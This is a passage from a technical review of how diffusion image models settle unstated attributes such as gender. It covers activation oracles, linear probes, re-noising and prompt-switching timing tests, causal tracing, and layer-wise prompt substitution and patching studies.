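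The oracle is Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A block's output has 1,024 image tokens in a 32 by 32 grid. Processing all of them for each question would take a lot of compute, so a small convolutional network first condenses the grid to 8 by 8. The resulting 64 vectors replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of the question. The oracle can therefore use the layout of the picture, unlike a probe on averaged activations. Training adjusts the convolutional network and a set of added weights but leaves Llama's original weights unchanged. The researchers trained a separate oracle for each of the three steps.

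They tested the oracles on 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions of each kind, against three controls. One gave the oracle no activations, and another gave it activations shuffled between questions. The third showed a vision-language model the estimate of the finished picture decoded at the same step. They give numerical accuracies only for step 6, with Gemini 3.8 Flash judging the answers.

| What answers the question | Details stated in the prompt | Details left open |
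|---|---|---|
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |
| Vision-language model with the decoded image | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle with shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Oracle without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |

Guesses succeed more often on questions about unstated details, so the oracle's higher score on them doesn't mean that they are easier to read. Using the right activations instead of shuffled ones adds 29 points for unstated details and 33 for stated ones. Yamamoto and colleagues plot the results for steps 6, 13 and 21, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. The oracle beats every control at all three steps. Its accuracy on stated details changes little between steps, while its accuracy on unstated ones tends to rise.

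The oracle was trained on millions of questions about partly denoised pictures, but the vision-language model had no such training. Some of the 23-point gap between them on unstated details may therefore come from this training rather than from information that the decoded image lacks.

It is also unclear how much information about an individual run the oracle extracts from the activations. Each prompt has only one image, so shuffling the activations removes information about both the prompt and the noise. If the model usually draws nurses as women, the oracle could detect "nurse" in the activations and output "a woman" without using anything specific to that run.

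Yamamoto and colleagues partly address this by comparing the oracle with an ordinary language model given the prompt, and with the vision-language model given the prompt and decoded image. The oracle beats both on unstated details at every step, but neither had learned this image model's tendencies from 500,000 of its pictures, as the oracle had. Generating several images from each prompt and shuffling activations only among images that share a prompt would show what the oracle reads about the individual run.

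### Steering through the oracle

An oracle might answer correctly by relying on patterns that have no effect on the picture. To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in the image model to make a chosen answer more likely when the oracle read block 20 at step 6. To get a pencil sketch, for example, they made "Pencil" more likely than "Photography" as the answer to a question about the medium. A second training term kept the oracle's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to the originals. A separate model then judged whether the finished pictures looked like pencil sketches.

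They did this for four artistic styles, sepia tones, a minimal composition, golden-hour light and rain, each with 32 prompts that left the attribute open. To keep a method from succeeding by replacing the whole scene, they limited the average change to the images, as measured by DreamSim, an image-distance score. Under the tightest limit, steering through the oracle succeeded in 40.6% of cases, against 16.4% for the same procedure using the vision-language model and 16.8% for Concept Sliders, an existing steering method. Under the loosest limit, the oracle reached 81.2% and Concept Sliders 75.8%.

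So for these attributes, the oracle reads something connected to what the model draws. The result doesn't show where the model makes the choice, because the added weights covered the attention layers of blocks 0 to 20 and acted at every step. The researchers also chose each method's steering strength using the same 32 prompts on which they reported its success, so all the rates are probably somewhat too high.

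### Finding the components behind an answer

The oracle can also help locate the parts of the denoiser that affect an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues scored 1,375 components in blocks 0 to 20. The components are attention heads, the offsets that attention layers add, and MLPs, which are small feed-forward networks that process each token separately. They scored each joint-attention head twice, once for what it takes from image tokens and once for what it takes from text tokens.

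The method starts with two runs from the same noise, whose prompts differ only in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. Let $M$ be the log-likelihood of the oracle's "red" answer minus that of its "blue" answer. With $w_c^{\text{red}}$ and $w_c^{\text{blue}}$ for what component $c$ adds to the image tokens in each run, its score is

$$\text{score}_c = \big(w_c^{\text{red}} - w_c^{\text{blue}}\big) \cdot \bar g_c,$$

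where $\bar g_c$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the component's output, averaged over 32 points between the two runs' inputs. This estimates how far swapping the component would move the oracle's answer, without having to carry out 1,375 separate swaps.

The researchers then made real swaps on new pairs, replacing the highest-scoring components' outputs at all 28 steps. A swap succeeded if the finished picture took on the other run's value for the attribute, and broken pictures counted as failures. The results cover 16 pairs for each of five attributes: rendering style, colour saturation, main subject, wetness and door colour.

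| Components swapped | Chosen with the oracle | Chosen with the vision-language model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 38.8% | 8.7% |
| 16 | 81.2% | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| 32 | 86.3% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

Across 80 pairs, the top four components changed the attribute in 45 and four random components changed it in 6, a difference far too large to be chance. Four components are about 0.3% of those scored, so a small part of the network can have a large effect.

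But the prompts in this test stated the door's colour, "red" in one run and "blue" in the other, so some of the high-scoring components may only carry the colour from the prompt into the image. The test therefore shows which components control a stated door colour, and an unstated colour might depend on other components.

Components that affect the whole image can also score highly. The MLPs in early blocks, especially block 0, scored highly for every attribute, and swapping them could transfer much of the other picture along with its door colour. Yamamoto and colleagues checked for this with prompts that didn't specify the attribute. They trained steering weights on only eight components at a time and generated 200 images for each of four changes.

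| Change | Top eight for this attribute | Top eight for another attribute | Eight random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door to blue | 33.0% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Dry to wet | 12.0% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| Vivid colours to greyscale | 33.0% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Photograph to oil painting | 59.5% | 27.5% | 19.0% |

This test is more relevant to implicit choices. The matching components did best for every change, so the scores pick out something specific to the attribute. But for door colour, components chosen for a different attribute did nearly as well, which suggests that much of the effect there is general.

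Adding up the scores by block gives a map of estimated influence, which differs between attributes. Block 14 has the largest share of influence on door colour at all three steps. For rendering style and saturation, block 0 gains influence over the run and overtakes block 14 by step 21. Blocks 0 and 14 together account for a smaller share of the influence on the main subject and wetness than on the other attributes. The map omits the last three blocks because the oracle reads the output of block 20, which later blocks can't affect.

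Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one image model, trained each oracle with one random seed, and used language models as judges without checking their judgments against people's. GPT-5.6 Luna both wrote the training answers and judged most of the results, which could favour an oracle that had learned Luna's wording. However, at step 6, Gemini's verdicts on the oracle's answers matched Luna's in over 90% of cases.

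The oracle also reads only image tokens, although joint attention lets the text tokens absorb information from the image. According to Yamamoto and colleagues, *Learning to Read the Contextual Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained a similar reader on the text tokens, using questions about pictures of one person. It found substantial information about the finished image in those tokens, even at early steps. Probing only the image tokens could therefore miss part of how a choice such as gender develops.

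### What a more powerful reader costs

The three kinds of reader differ greatly in size and in the training they need. The figures below are for a gender probe on a 1,280-channel layer, DiffLens's autoencoder for Stable Diffusion, and the oracle for one denoising step.

| | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | 1,281 | about 13 million | 197 million, added to a model of 8 billion |
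| Training data | about 3,000 labelled images | 100,000 unlabelled images | 500,000 images with 2.5 million questions and answers |
| Questions it can answer | one | none until someone interprets the features | any that can be put in words |
| Can read non-linear encodings | no | only to a limited extent | yes |

Of the three methods, only linear probes take little enough compute to train separately for every layer and step. Training one oracle takes about nine days on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so covering all 28 steps would take roughly 250 days on one card. Each oracle worked best near the step it was trained on, so a single oracle couldn't cover the others. Yamamoto and colleagues report accuracy by step but not by block, which leaves open whether unstated details are easier to read at block 8, 14 or 20.

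Any of these readers can detect information that the denoiser doesn't use, though a linear probe finds only what the next layer could easily read. An autoencoder learns whatever helps to reconstruct the activations, including variation that may never affect the picture. The risk is greatest with the oracle, which can combine evidence from the whole grid through its own many layers and may infer a detail that the denoiser has not yet computed. Its steering test reduces this concern for style, lighting and weather, but did not include gender, age or race.

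Training the same oracle on the noisy latent, as suggested earlier for a gender probe, would show how much of its accuracy comes from the denoiser's layers and how much from the oracle's own ability to interpret a noisy picture.

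## When a choice becomes readable and when it becomes fixed

Ranking layers by their mean accuracy over a whole run hides when the attribute becomes readable. Suppose a probe on one layer scores 55% for the first 15 of 50 steps and 95% for the other 35. Its mean is 83%, the same as a second layer that scores 83% throughout. Only the second layer separates women from men while the latent is still mostly noise, and seeing that difference requires a map with a column for each denoising step.

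A column for each step still shows only when a choice becomes readable. To find out when it becomes fixed, researchers replace the noise in a finished picture, change the prompt partway through a run, or add fresh noise along the way. They measure time differently, so the percentages below give the share of the run completed, from 0% (pure noise) to 100% (the finished picture).

### Probe accuracy over the run

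Zaleska and colleagues plot the test accuracy of their gender probes at each step for several selected layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Accuracy is lower in the first steps and rises afterwards. They don't give the numerical values, so the plot shows the order of events more clearly than the steps at which they happen.

They begin steering only at step 15, partly because the probes that supply the steering directions are less accurate before then. Starting later also preserves more of the original picture. In their example images, a late start still changes the person's apparent age but keeps the composition closer to the original.

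They don't state the total number of steps. If it is 50, as the storage figures suggest, step 15 comes at 30% of the run. With 25 steps it would be 60%, so the timing is provisional. Steering from step 15 still brings the mix of men and women close to even. Gender is therefore readable by then, but a push on the activations can still change it. (*FAIRFLOW* intervenes early in the run instead.)

Other methods might detect gender sooner, because logistic regression on averaged activations is a weak one. For example, Yamamoto and colleagues' activation oracle scored well above its controls on questions about unstated details at step 6 of 28, or 21% of the run, though in a different model.

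### Re-noising a finished picture

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, study the narrow intervals in which a diffusion model settles particular features of a picture. They add enough noise to a finished picture to take it back to time $t$, run the denoiser to the end, and check whether the new picture has the same attribute. A little noise changes only fine details, while a lot erases the original, so the result is a fresh draw from the model. If agreement between the old and new pictures drops sharply over a short range of $t$, that range is the critical window for the attribute.

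The gender test used 200 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from the prompt "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician". CLIP labelled each picture by whether it matched the prompt better with "male" or "female" added. Agreement fell from over 80% at $t = 80$ to roughly 50% at $t = 84$. The scale apparently runs to 100, so this window is 16% to 20% into the run. With 200 pictures the standard error is at most about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the drop.

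How far agreement can fall depends on how balanced the model's outcomes are. If a share $p$ of the pictures show men, two unrelated pictures agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

The agreement expected by chance is 50% for an even split, which is about where Li and Chen's curve ends. For a 90 to 10 split, like that of Stable Diffusion 1.5, it is 82%. With that split, agreement would stay high even after the noise had erased everything, so a nearly flat curve would not show that gender was stable.

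### Why the change can be sudden

An example with two clusters shows why a gradual increase in noise can produce a sudden change. Suppose all pictures of men lie in one round cluster and all pictures of women in another of the same size, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Adding noise multiplies every picture by a shrinking factor $\alpha_t$ and fills in the lost variation with random numbers. The clusters keep their width while their centres move together. Let the noisy centres be $2m$ apart. If the denoiser is perfect and adds fresh noise as it runs, a re-noised picture returns to its own cluster with probability

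$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2m(m+\xi)}}\right],$$

where $\xi$ is a standard normal random number. The fraction is the probability, given the noisy picture, that it came from its own cluster.

| Distance between noisy centres, in standard deviations | Pictures that return to their own cluster |
|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 53% |

If the centres start 600 standard deviations apart, nearly every picture returns to its own cluster until $\alpha_t$ has shrunk to about 1/100. When $\alpha_t$ reaches 1/600, 40% end up in the other cluster. In Li and Chen's theory $\alpha_t = e^{-t}$, so this change takes about 1.8 units of time whatever the initial distance. A larger distance only delays the change, in proportion to the logarithm of the distance.

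Their theorem covers more than two clusters. For re-noising to preserve a broad feature while losing a finer one, the noise must be strong enough to blend the clusters that share the broad feature, but weak enough to keep them separate from all the others. Li and Chen illustrate this with four clusters on a line, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. One could think of the first two as young and old men and the last two as young and old women, with age making a much smaller difference than gender. With a tolerance of 0.1, their formulas guarantee that a man re-noised to between about $t = 7.6$ and $t = 8.2$ comes back as a man of random age. When the model generates a picture from noise, gender becomes fixed before age.

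The theorem assumes that the denoiser is perfect and that each cluster has a single peak. Li and Chen acknowledge that it doesn't fit features that vary continuously, such as colour or height. The theorem explains why sudden changes can occur, but not when gender should become fixed in Stable Diffusion, since nobody has measured the distances between the relevant clusters.

They also tested 250 generated pictures of cars, using 500 denoising steps. Agreement on the background dropped by 25% between 2% and 4% of the way through the run ($t = 490$ to $t = 480$). Agreement on the car's size dropped by 15% between 2% and 6%, and agreement on colour dropped more gradually, between 6% and 10%. This fits the idea that the model settles large features first. However, the prompt specified an "empty street" and a "brightly colored car". The denoiser receives the same prompt after re-noising and can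 use it to restore these features, so agreement on them doesn't prove that the noisy picture had preserved them.

### Uncertainty about the noisy picture

*Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (Handke, Koulischer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in a measure that needs no new pictures. It estimates how uncertain an ideal classifier would be about a picture's class given only the noisy version. With two equally common classes, the uncertainty is one bit for pure noise and zero for a clear picture. The uncertainty falls fastest in the intermediate stages and hardly at all in the final ones. The timing varies considerably between classes.

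*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a measure of this kind to Stable Diffusion 1.5, using pairs of prompts that differ in a small detail. Uncertainty about local details, such as whether the image contains a cat or a window, falls later than uncertainty about broad features of the scene. The prompts name these details, so the result is about stated attributes.

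This is consistent with the argument from determinism, under which the latent contains the same amount of information about gender at every step, because the two claims treat noise differently. In a deterministic run, the noise in the latent is the specific noise that leads to the finished image. When researchers measure uncertainty, they instead treat the latent as a picture with unknown, independent noise added, which removes much of the evidence about its class.

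Li and Chen contrast re-noising with the branching method of Georgiev and colleagues, who stop a run partway and repeat the rest several times with new random draws. Branching requires a sampler that adds noise as it goes, because a deterministic sampler would produce the same ending every time. Re-noising works with either kind of sampler and doesn't require a record of the picture's original run. But the added noise can change the attribute, so Li and Chen expect re-noising to date features somewhat later in the run than branching does.

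### Switching the prompt during the run

Random noise doesn't push the picture towards any particular outcome. A new prompt does, at every remaining step. Sammani and colleagues call the prompt-switching test described earlier Prompt-Conditioned Intervention. With $\tau$ for the fraction of the run still to come, their insertion-success curve $C(\tau)$ is the share of runs in which the new concept, such as "old", appears in the finished picture. Earlier switches succeed more often, so $C$ rises with $\tau$. They summarise each curve by its crossing times:

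$$\tau_q = \min\{\tau : C(\tau) \ge q\}$$

For instance, a $\tau_{50}$ of 0.46 means that a switch made after 54% of the run still works half the time. The gap between $\tau_{70}$ and $\tau_{50}$ shows how abruptly the success rate falls.

The experiments tested about 800 concept descriptions, with 100 seeds each, on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-alpha, a diffusion transformer. The vision-language model Qwen-VL-3B judged whether the concept appeared. Three other judges gave similar curves for a set of animals, and rewording the prompts did not change the order of events.

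Style, time of day, weather, season and colour became fixed early. Age and gender followed mid-run, and accessories were usually the last of a person's attributes to be fixed. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, ethnicity could often be introduced later than age or gender. The crossing times printed for accessories convert as follows:

| Model | Share of run completed when 70% of switches succeed | Share of run completed when 50% succeed |
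|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% | 54% |
| SDXL | 47% | 59% |

Physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached the 50% point much earlier, after 31% of the run.

The two rectified-flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, tended to fix concepts earlier and more abruptly than the other three. Their transformer architecture can't fully explain this, because PixArt-alpha is also a transformer and Sammani and colleagues group it with the slower models. The comparison can't establish rectified flow as the cause either, because the two models also use joint attention, and the same fraction of a run can correspond to different amounts of noise in models with different schedules.

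*CAST* (2026) provides a rough check on how early recent models establish a picture. At every step, it decodes an estimate of the finished image and uses CLIP to measure how well this matches the prompt. The match improves steeply, then levels off 11% of the way through the run in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then the estimates show the scene's main layout, but an attribute such as gender could still be undecided.

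### Unusual combinations

An unusual combination requires an earlier switch. In SDXL, a switch to "baby" worked later in the run for a playground than for a bus stop. A switch to medical scrubs worked later in a hospital scene than in a street scene, while a switch to a suit worked later in the street scene. Switching to a female football player or a male cashier had to happen earlier than switching to the more typical gender for each job.

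So a model may not fix gender at any single step. If "doctor" pulls the picture towards a man at every step, switching to a woman takes more of the run because it has to overcome that pull. This is further evidence that a prompt can influence an attribute it doesn't specify.

### Which runs enter the test

Sammani and colleagues discard seeds that would have shown the concept anyway, so the remaining runs are less typical. If a prompt produces men nine times in ten, the test for "man" uses only the one run in ten that would have produced a woman.

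When too few suitable seeds remain, they also give the concept as a negative prompt, which steers the sampler away from it. If the concept is common, the run may then move away from it more strongly before the switch than an ordinary run would. The resulting curve is useful for understanding editing, but it doesn't directly show how gender is settled under the unmodified prompt.

Sammani and colleagues leave the crossing time undefined for the combinations that never reach a 50% success rate, so their averages presumably exclude the concepts that were hardest to insert.

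An early switch can also succeed by producing a largely different picture. An editing test with 88 pairs of prompts used CLIP to measure how similar the edited picture was to the original. The similarity was 0.93 for switches made at the point of 30% success, 0.89 at 50% and 0.77 at 90%. A successful early switch to "old" may therefore show a different person who is old instead of an older version of the same person.

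### When a late switch fails

A late switch may fail because the text no longer has much influence on the network, even if the attribute itself could still change. *DifFRACT* traced which internal features contribute to 20 chosen image features in FLUX.1 schnell, which needs only four steps, and found that the text stream's share of these connections fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image stream's share rose from 8.5% to only 63.9%, so the text keeps its influence longer. *ELROND* (2026), which looks for directions of change within a prompt's meaning, also found that sensitivity to the prompt was strongest at the early, noisy steps.

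Sammani and colleagues also tried removing concepts, by starting with "an old person" and switching to "a person". This stopped working considerably earlier in the run than adding a concept did. They suggest that starting with the concept primes the model towards it. A simpler reason may be that "a person" doesn't mention youth, so it does little to change a face that already looks old. An attribute can therefore be fixed under a prompt that leaves it open but still change under one that names the alternative.

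### Adding noise during the run

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked whether the choice of sampler makes a model more biased than its training data. Their clearest evidence about timing comes from Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its usual background colour in 90% of the training pictures. They generated new digits with a sampler that can add fresh noise during a chosen part of the run, and counted how many had the usual colour.

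Noise levels in this sampler fall from 80 to almost zero. Adding fresh noise made no difference to the colour counts while the level was above 40 or below 5. Roos and colleagues suggest that the colour is still undecided above 40 and already settled below 5. Between those levels, fresh noise made the usual colours more common. They suggest this happens because most paths through the run lead to the usual colour, so a random jump lands on one of those paths more often than on a path to a rare colour.

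The researchers kept the sampler's default step spacing, in which the seventh root of the noise level falls in equal amounts from 80 to 0.002. With this spacing, level 40 comes 12% of the way through the run and level 5 comes at 42%. In ten example runs, the researchers could guess the final colour of six of the digits from the average colour of the noisy picture, starting at level 15, or about 27% of the run.

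The colour was therefore readable within the window in which noise could affect it, but that doesn't prove it could still change when it became readable. The windows they describe show only that the sensitive period lies somewhere between levels 40 and 5, and it could have ended near 15. They also caution that colour may appear early only in this dataset. Unlike a moustache, a background colour fills most of the picture and survives noise well.

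Roos and colleagues varied the number of sampling steps for faces and for Stable Diffusion, but did not repeat the timing test on either. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer" in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% with more steps. The sampler was deterministic, so random jumps can't explain the increase. They suspect that runs with few steps make larger numerical errors early on, and that these errors lead some runs to rarer outcomes. A layer map made with 50 steps may therefore describe a slightly different mix of outcomes from one made with 20.

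### The tests on one timeline

| Share of run completed | Event | Model | Time in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4% | A car's background begins to survive re-noising | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | $t$ = 490 to 480, of 500 |
| 6–10% | A car's colour begins to survive re-noising | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | $t$ = 470 to 450, of 500 |
| 16–20% | Gender begins to survive re-noising | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | $t$ = 84 to 80, apparently of 100 |
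| about 30% | Gender probes are accurate enough for steering | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | step 15, probably of 50 |
| 31% | Half of switches to a physical trait still succeed | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | $\tau_{50}$ = 0.69 |
| 54% | Half of switches to an accessory still succeed | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | $\tau_{50}$ = 0.46 |

Sammani and colleagues plot the crossing times for gender without giving the numbers, but they place gender in the middle of the run. Together, the results suggest that a linear probe can read gender about 30% of the way through the run, and that a new prompt can still change it for some time afterwards.

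In the re-noising test, gender appears fixed earlier in the run than the probe can read it. But a picture can keep its gender through re-noising only if the noisy latent still contains evidence of it, because the prompt doesn't mention gender and the denoiser has no other record of the original. Gender must therefore be readable by about 20% of the run to something as capable as the denoiser, although a linear probe on averaged activations may need longer. Surviving random noise is also a much weaker form of being fixed than resisting a prompt that asks for the opposite gender.

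The gender results come from different models and prompts, so their order could change in a direct comparison. Such a comparison could run all three tests on "a photo of a person" in Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 100 seeds and all 50 steps, the prompt switches and re-noising would take about as much computation as generating 5,000 ordinary pictures, on top of the 3,000 already needed for the probes.

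## Whether an unstated attribute is handled like a stated one

The prompt-switching test changes an unstated attribute by stating it. Most research on where attributes take effect also states them, adding words like "woman" or "Van Gogh" to the prompt and looking for the layers where those words make a difference. Zaleska and colleagues object that this hides how the network determines an attribute that the prompt leaves unstated. They propose that implicit choices have a different mechanism from the one that follows the prompt's wording.

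The objection is partly right, because self-attention layers in a U-Net take in no text, so an experiment that varies the text layer by layer can't test them directly. The claim that stated and unstated attributes are handled by separate mechanisms is harder to establish. It also matters more, because if the network handles stated and unstated gender alike, researchers can study implicit choices with pairs of prompts that differ in one word. Such pairs supply as many women as men and need no outside classifier.

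### Causal tracing

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted a method called causal tracing from research on language models. For a prompt such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", it compares three runs:

1. The clean run uses the prompt as it stands, and the researcher records each layer's activations.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", so the picture loses the style.
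3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but replaces a single layer's activations with those from the clean run, at every denoising step.

If the style comes back, that layer's activations are enough to produce it. With $S(x, c)$ for CLIP's similarity between picture $x$ and the original caption $c$, the effect of layer $l$ is

$$E_l = \left|\,S(x_{\text{restored}}^{(l)}, c) - S(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\right|.$$

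The study traced objects, styles, colours and actions through Stable Diffusion. Many separate U-Net layers could restore the picture, with more of them in the up blocks than elsewhere, and the set differed between attributes. The U-Net's first self-attention layer restored only style, and the mid-block's cross-attention layer restored only actions. In the text encoder, by contrast, all four attributes could be restored at a single place, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the attribute's subject.

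Zaleska and colleagues cite this study, among others, for the view that cross-attention brings in meaning while self-attention handles layout, but its U-Net results suggest the opposite. Basu and colleagues state that self-attention layers and convolutional blocks hold much of the knowledge and that cross-attention layers are not causally important, though in saying so they overlook their own result for actions. All their prompts named the attribute, so the advantage of self-attention over cross-attention is not limited to unstated attributes.

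The result for style suggests where that advantage comes from. In each denoising step, the U-Net's first self-attention layer runs before any cross-attention brings in the prompt, so it can only get Van Gogh's style from the latent, which earlier steps have already changed. Copying its activations into the corrupted run brings in part of a half-finished Van Gogh picture. Causal tracing therefore finds layers that carry an attribute, which needn't be the layers where the prompt first affects the image.

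### Giving some layers a different prompt

Prompt injection is a method for finding the layers where the prompt affects the image. Every cross-attention layer normally receives the same encoded prompt, but the architecture doesn't require this, so a researcher can give a few layers a different one.

Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth Multiple Words*, varied the prompt by layer and by denoising stage at once. In one test they sent contradictory instructions to the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion. Some layers received "red", others "green" or "blue", and the animal and its pose varied too. The picture showed a red cat, standing. By comparing it with the instructions, they worked out which ones had taken effect:

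| Attribute | Cross-attention layers | Share of run completed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, such as standing or sitting | 6–9 | 0–20% |
| Colour and style | 3–5 and 10–13 | 0–40% |
| Object, such as cat or cow | 6–9 | 20–80% |

Layers 6 to 9 are the last layer of the downsampling path, the mid-block and the first two layers of the upsampling path. The self-attention layers that Zaleska and colleagues selected for gender are at positions 7 to 10. The cross-attention map of stated objects and the self-attention map of unstated gender therefore largely overlap in depth. This is only mild evidence that the model handles stated and unstated attributes in the same way, because the smallest grids may suit any property of the whole object, stated or not.

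A year later, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, turned injection into a systematic search called LocoGen. They wanted a method that worked on newer models, because causal tracing found no single decisive place in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd. LocoGen chooses a window of $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers, starting at layer $j$. With $c$ for the original prompt's vectors and $c'$ for the replacement's, layer $l$ receives

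$$c_l = \begin{cases} c' & \text{if } j \le l < j + m \\ c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To find the layers that control style, LocoGen might use $c$ to encode "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and $c'$ to encode "a house in the style of a painting", with the same initial noise. It slides the window along the network, measures how much of the style CLIP still detects, and keeps the smallest window that removes enough of it. Considering only adjacent layers shortens the search, since SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers form 68 windows of three but 54,740 possible sets of three. It also means that LocoGen can't find two distant layers that jointly control the style.

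The windows contained two to five layers, starting at these positions:

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the injected prompt, and confirmed the intended change 92.58% of the time. In DeepFloyd, where the window started depended on the prompt. It started at layer 6 for "the British Monarch" and at layer 12 for "the President of the United States".

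The 2023 finding that knowledge is spread across many layers is compatible with the 2024 finding that a few layers control it. A few cross-attention layers may be mainly responsible for introducing a style, even though many layers carry it afterward.

The tests for facts are directly relevant to implicit choices. In one test, Basu and colleagues gave most layers the prompt "President of the United States", which names no person, and gave the window "Joe Biden". They were thus injecting an answer into an underspecified prompt, nearly the same prompt that Zaleska and colleagues later probed in SDXL. Injection picked out three to five cross-attention layers starting at layer 45, while Zaleska and colleagues' probing picked out 20 self-attention layers. Comparing the depths of the two sets would be informative, but Zaleska and colleagues don't name their layers.

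Even a match would not fully answer their objection. Injecting the words "Joe Biden" adds vectors to the image that are never present in an ordinary run, so the choice of Donald Trump in an ordinary run could have happened elsewhere.

### Injection when the prompt leaves gender open

Zaleska and colleagues also ran their own injection experiment on gender, age and race. Their general prompts inserted an occupation into templates such as "portrait of a {}". Five of the occupations are associated with women (nurse, housekeeper, receptionist, secretary and librarian) and five with men (construction worker, doctor, lawyer, farmer and CEO). One cross-attention layer received a specific prompt such as "image of a woman" at every step, while all the other layers received the general one. They generated three pictures per prompt from different seeds and ranked the layers by how strongly the injection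 moved the pictures towards the named attribute.

This protocol replaces "doctor" with "woman" at the chosen layer, which changes two things at once. If "doctor" was pushing the picture towards a man at that layer, removing it could change the gender even if "woman" had no effect. Injecting "image of a person" instead would separate the two effects. It would also test implicit choices more directly, because neither prompt would name a gender.

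To check the ranking, they fine-tuned the cross-attention layers that ranked highest under injection. They generated the training images from prompts that named the attribute, but paired each image with the general prompt. The table gives the Fairness Discrepancy (FD) after fine-tuning, where lower is better.

| Layers fine-tuned | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
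| Chosen at random | 0.542 | 0.733 | 0.537 |
| Chosen by injection | 0.515 | 0.699 | 0.485 |

Injection did slightly better than random choice for all three attributes. For gender, the three rows correspond to splits of about 90 to 10, 88 to 12 and 86 to 14 for a single prompt. Fine-tuning the cross-attention layers in the blocks selected by probing gave 0.535, so on this test probing was no better than injection at choosing cross-attention layers. But fine-tuning changed so little in every case that the results are hardly enough to rank the methods.

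Zaleska and colleagues also argue that cross-attention is "agnostic" about gender when the prompt has no word for it. The method in Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, shows one way in which this is too strong. It takes the queries that image positions produce in an ordinary run and compares them with keys for a word that the prompt never contained, such as "woman":

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{image}}\,K_{\text{woman}}^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

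The result is a map of where attention to "woman" would fall in the partly generated image if the prompt contained the word. Chakraborty and colleagues compute these maps for each block and measure how much the areas that respond most to a gender overlap with those that respond most to a profession. They treat a large overlap as a sign of bias, though some overlap is unavoidable because a picture of a woman who is a doctor shows both in the same place.

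If the maps differ between runs that end in a woman and runs that end in a man, the queries carry information about the unstated gender. But the maps can't show that cross-attention makes the figure a woman, because the values for "woman" never enter the actual run.

### Patching between two stated genders

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen and colleagues used prompts that name an attribute to find the layers that matter for it in diffusion transformers. They then used those layers to change images generated from prompts that don't mention the attribute. This partly tests whether findings about stated attributes carry over to unstated ones.

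They begin with two prompts that have the same occupation but differ in one demographic word, and run both from the same seed. They then repeat the source run and replace the output of one transformer block with the output from the target run. The replacement covers only the image tokens and only the early part of the run, from $t = 1.0$ (pure noise) to $t = 0.7$. With $x_l$ for the patched picture and $x_{\text{target}}$ for the target, block $l$ scores

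$$C(l) = 1 - \text{LPIPS}(x_l, x_{\text{target}}),$$

where LPIPS is a standard measure of how different two pictures look.

Chen and colleagues replace a block's "residual output", which probably means what the block adds to the running sum. If they had replaced the sum itself, patching a late block would have overwritten nearly everything the image tokens had gathered during the step, and the scores would tend to rise with depth. Instead, the scores in FLUX.1-dev had separate peaks at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54. The peaks in Stable Diffusion 3 were less distinct, and they chose the six top-scoring layers (0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22). They call these layers "semantic binding hubs".

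Because the score compares whole pictures, it also counts changes in the background. This confound is smaller if the prompts use the study's basic template, "a photo of a face", because a face then fills most of the frame. Running a gender classifier on the patched pictures would avoid the confound, and the study already uses one to evaluate its debiasing. The score also needs a baseline, because two pictures from the same seed and nearly the same prompt already look alike, so every block's score starts well above zero.

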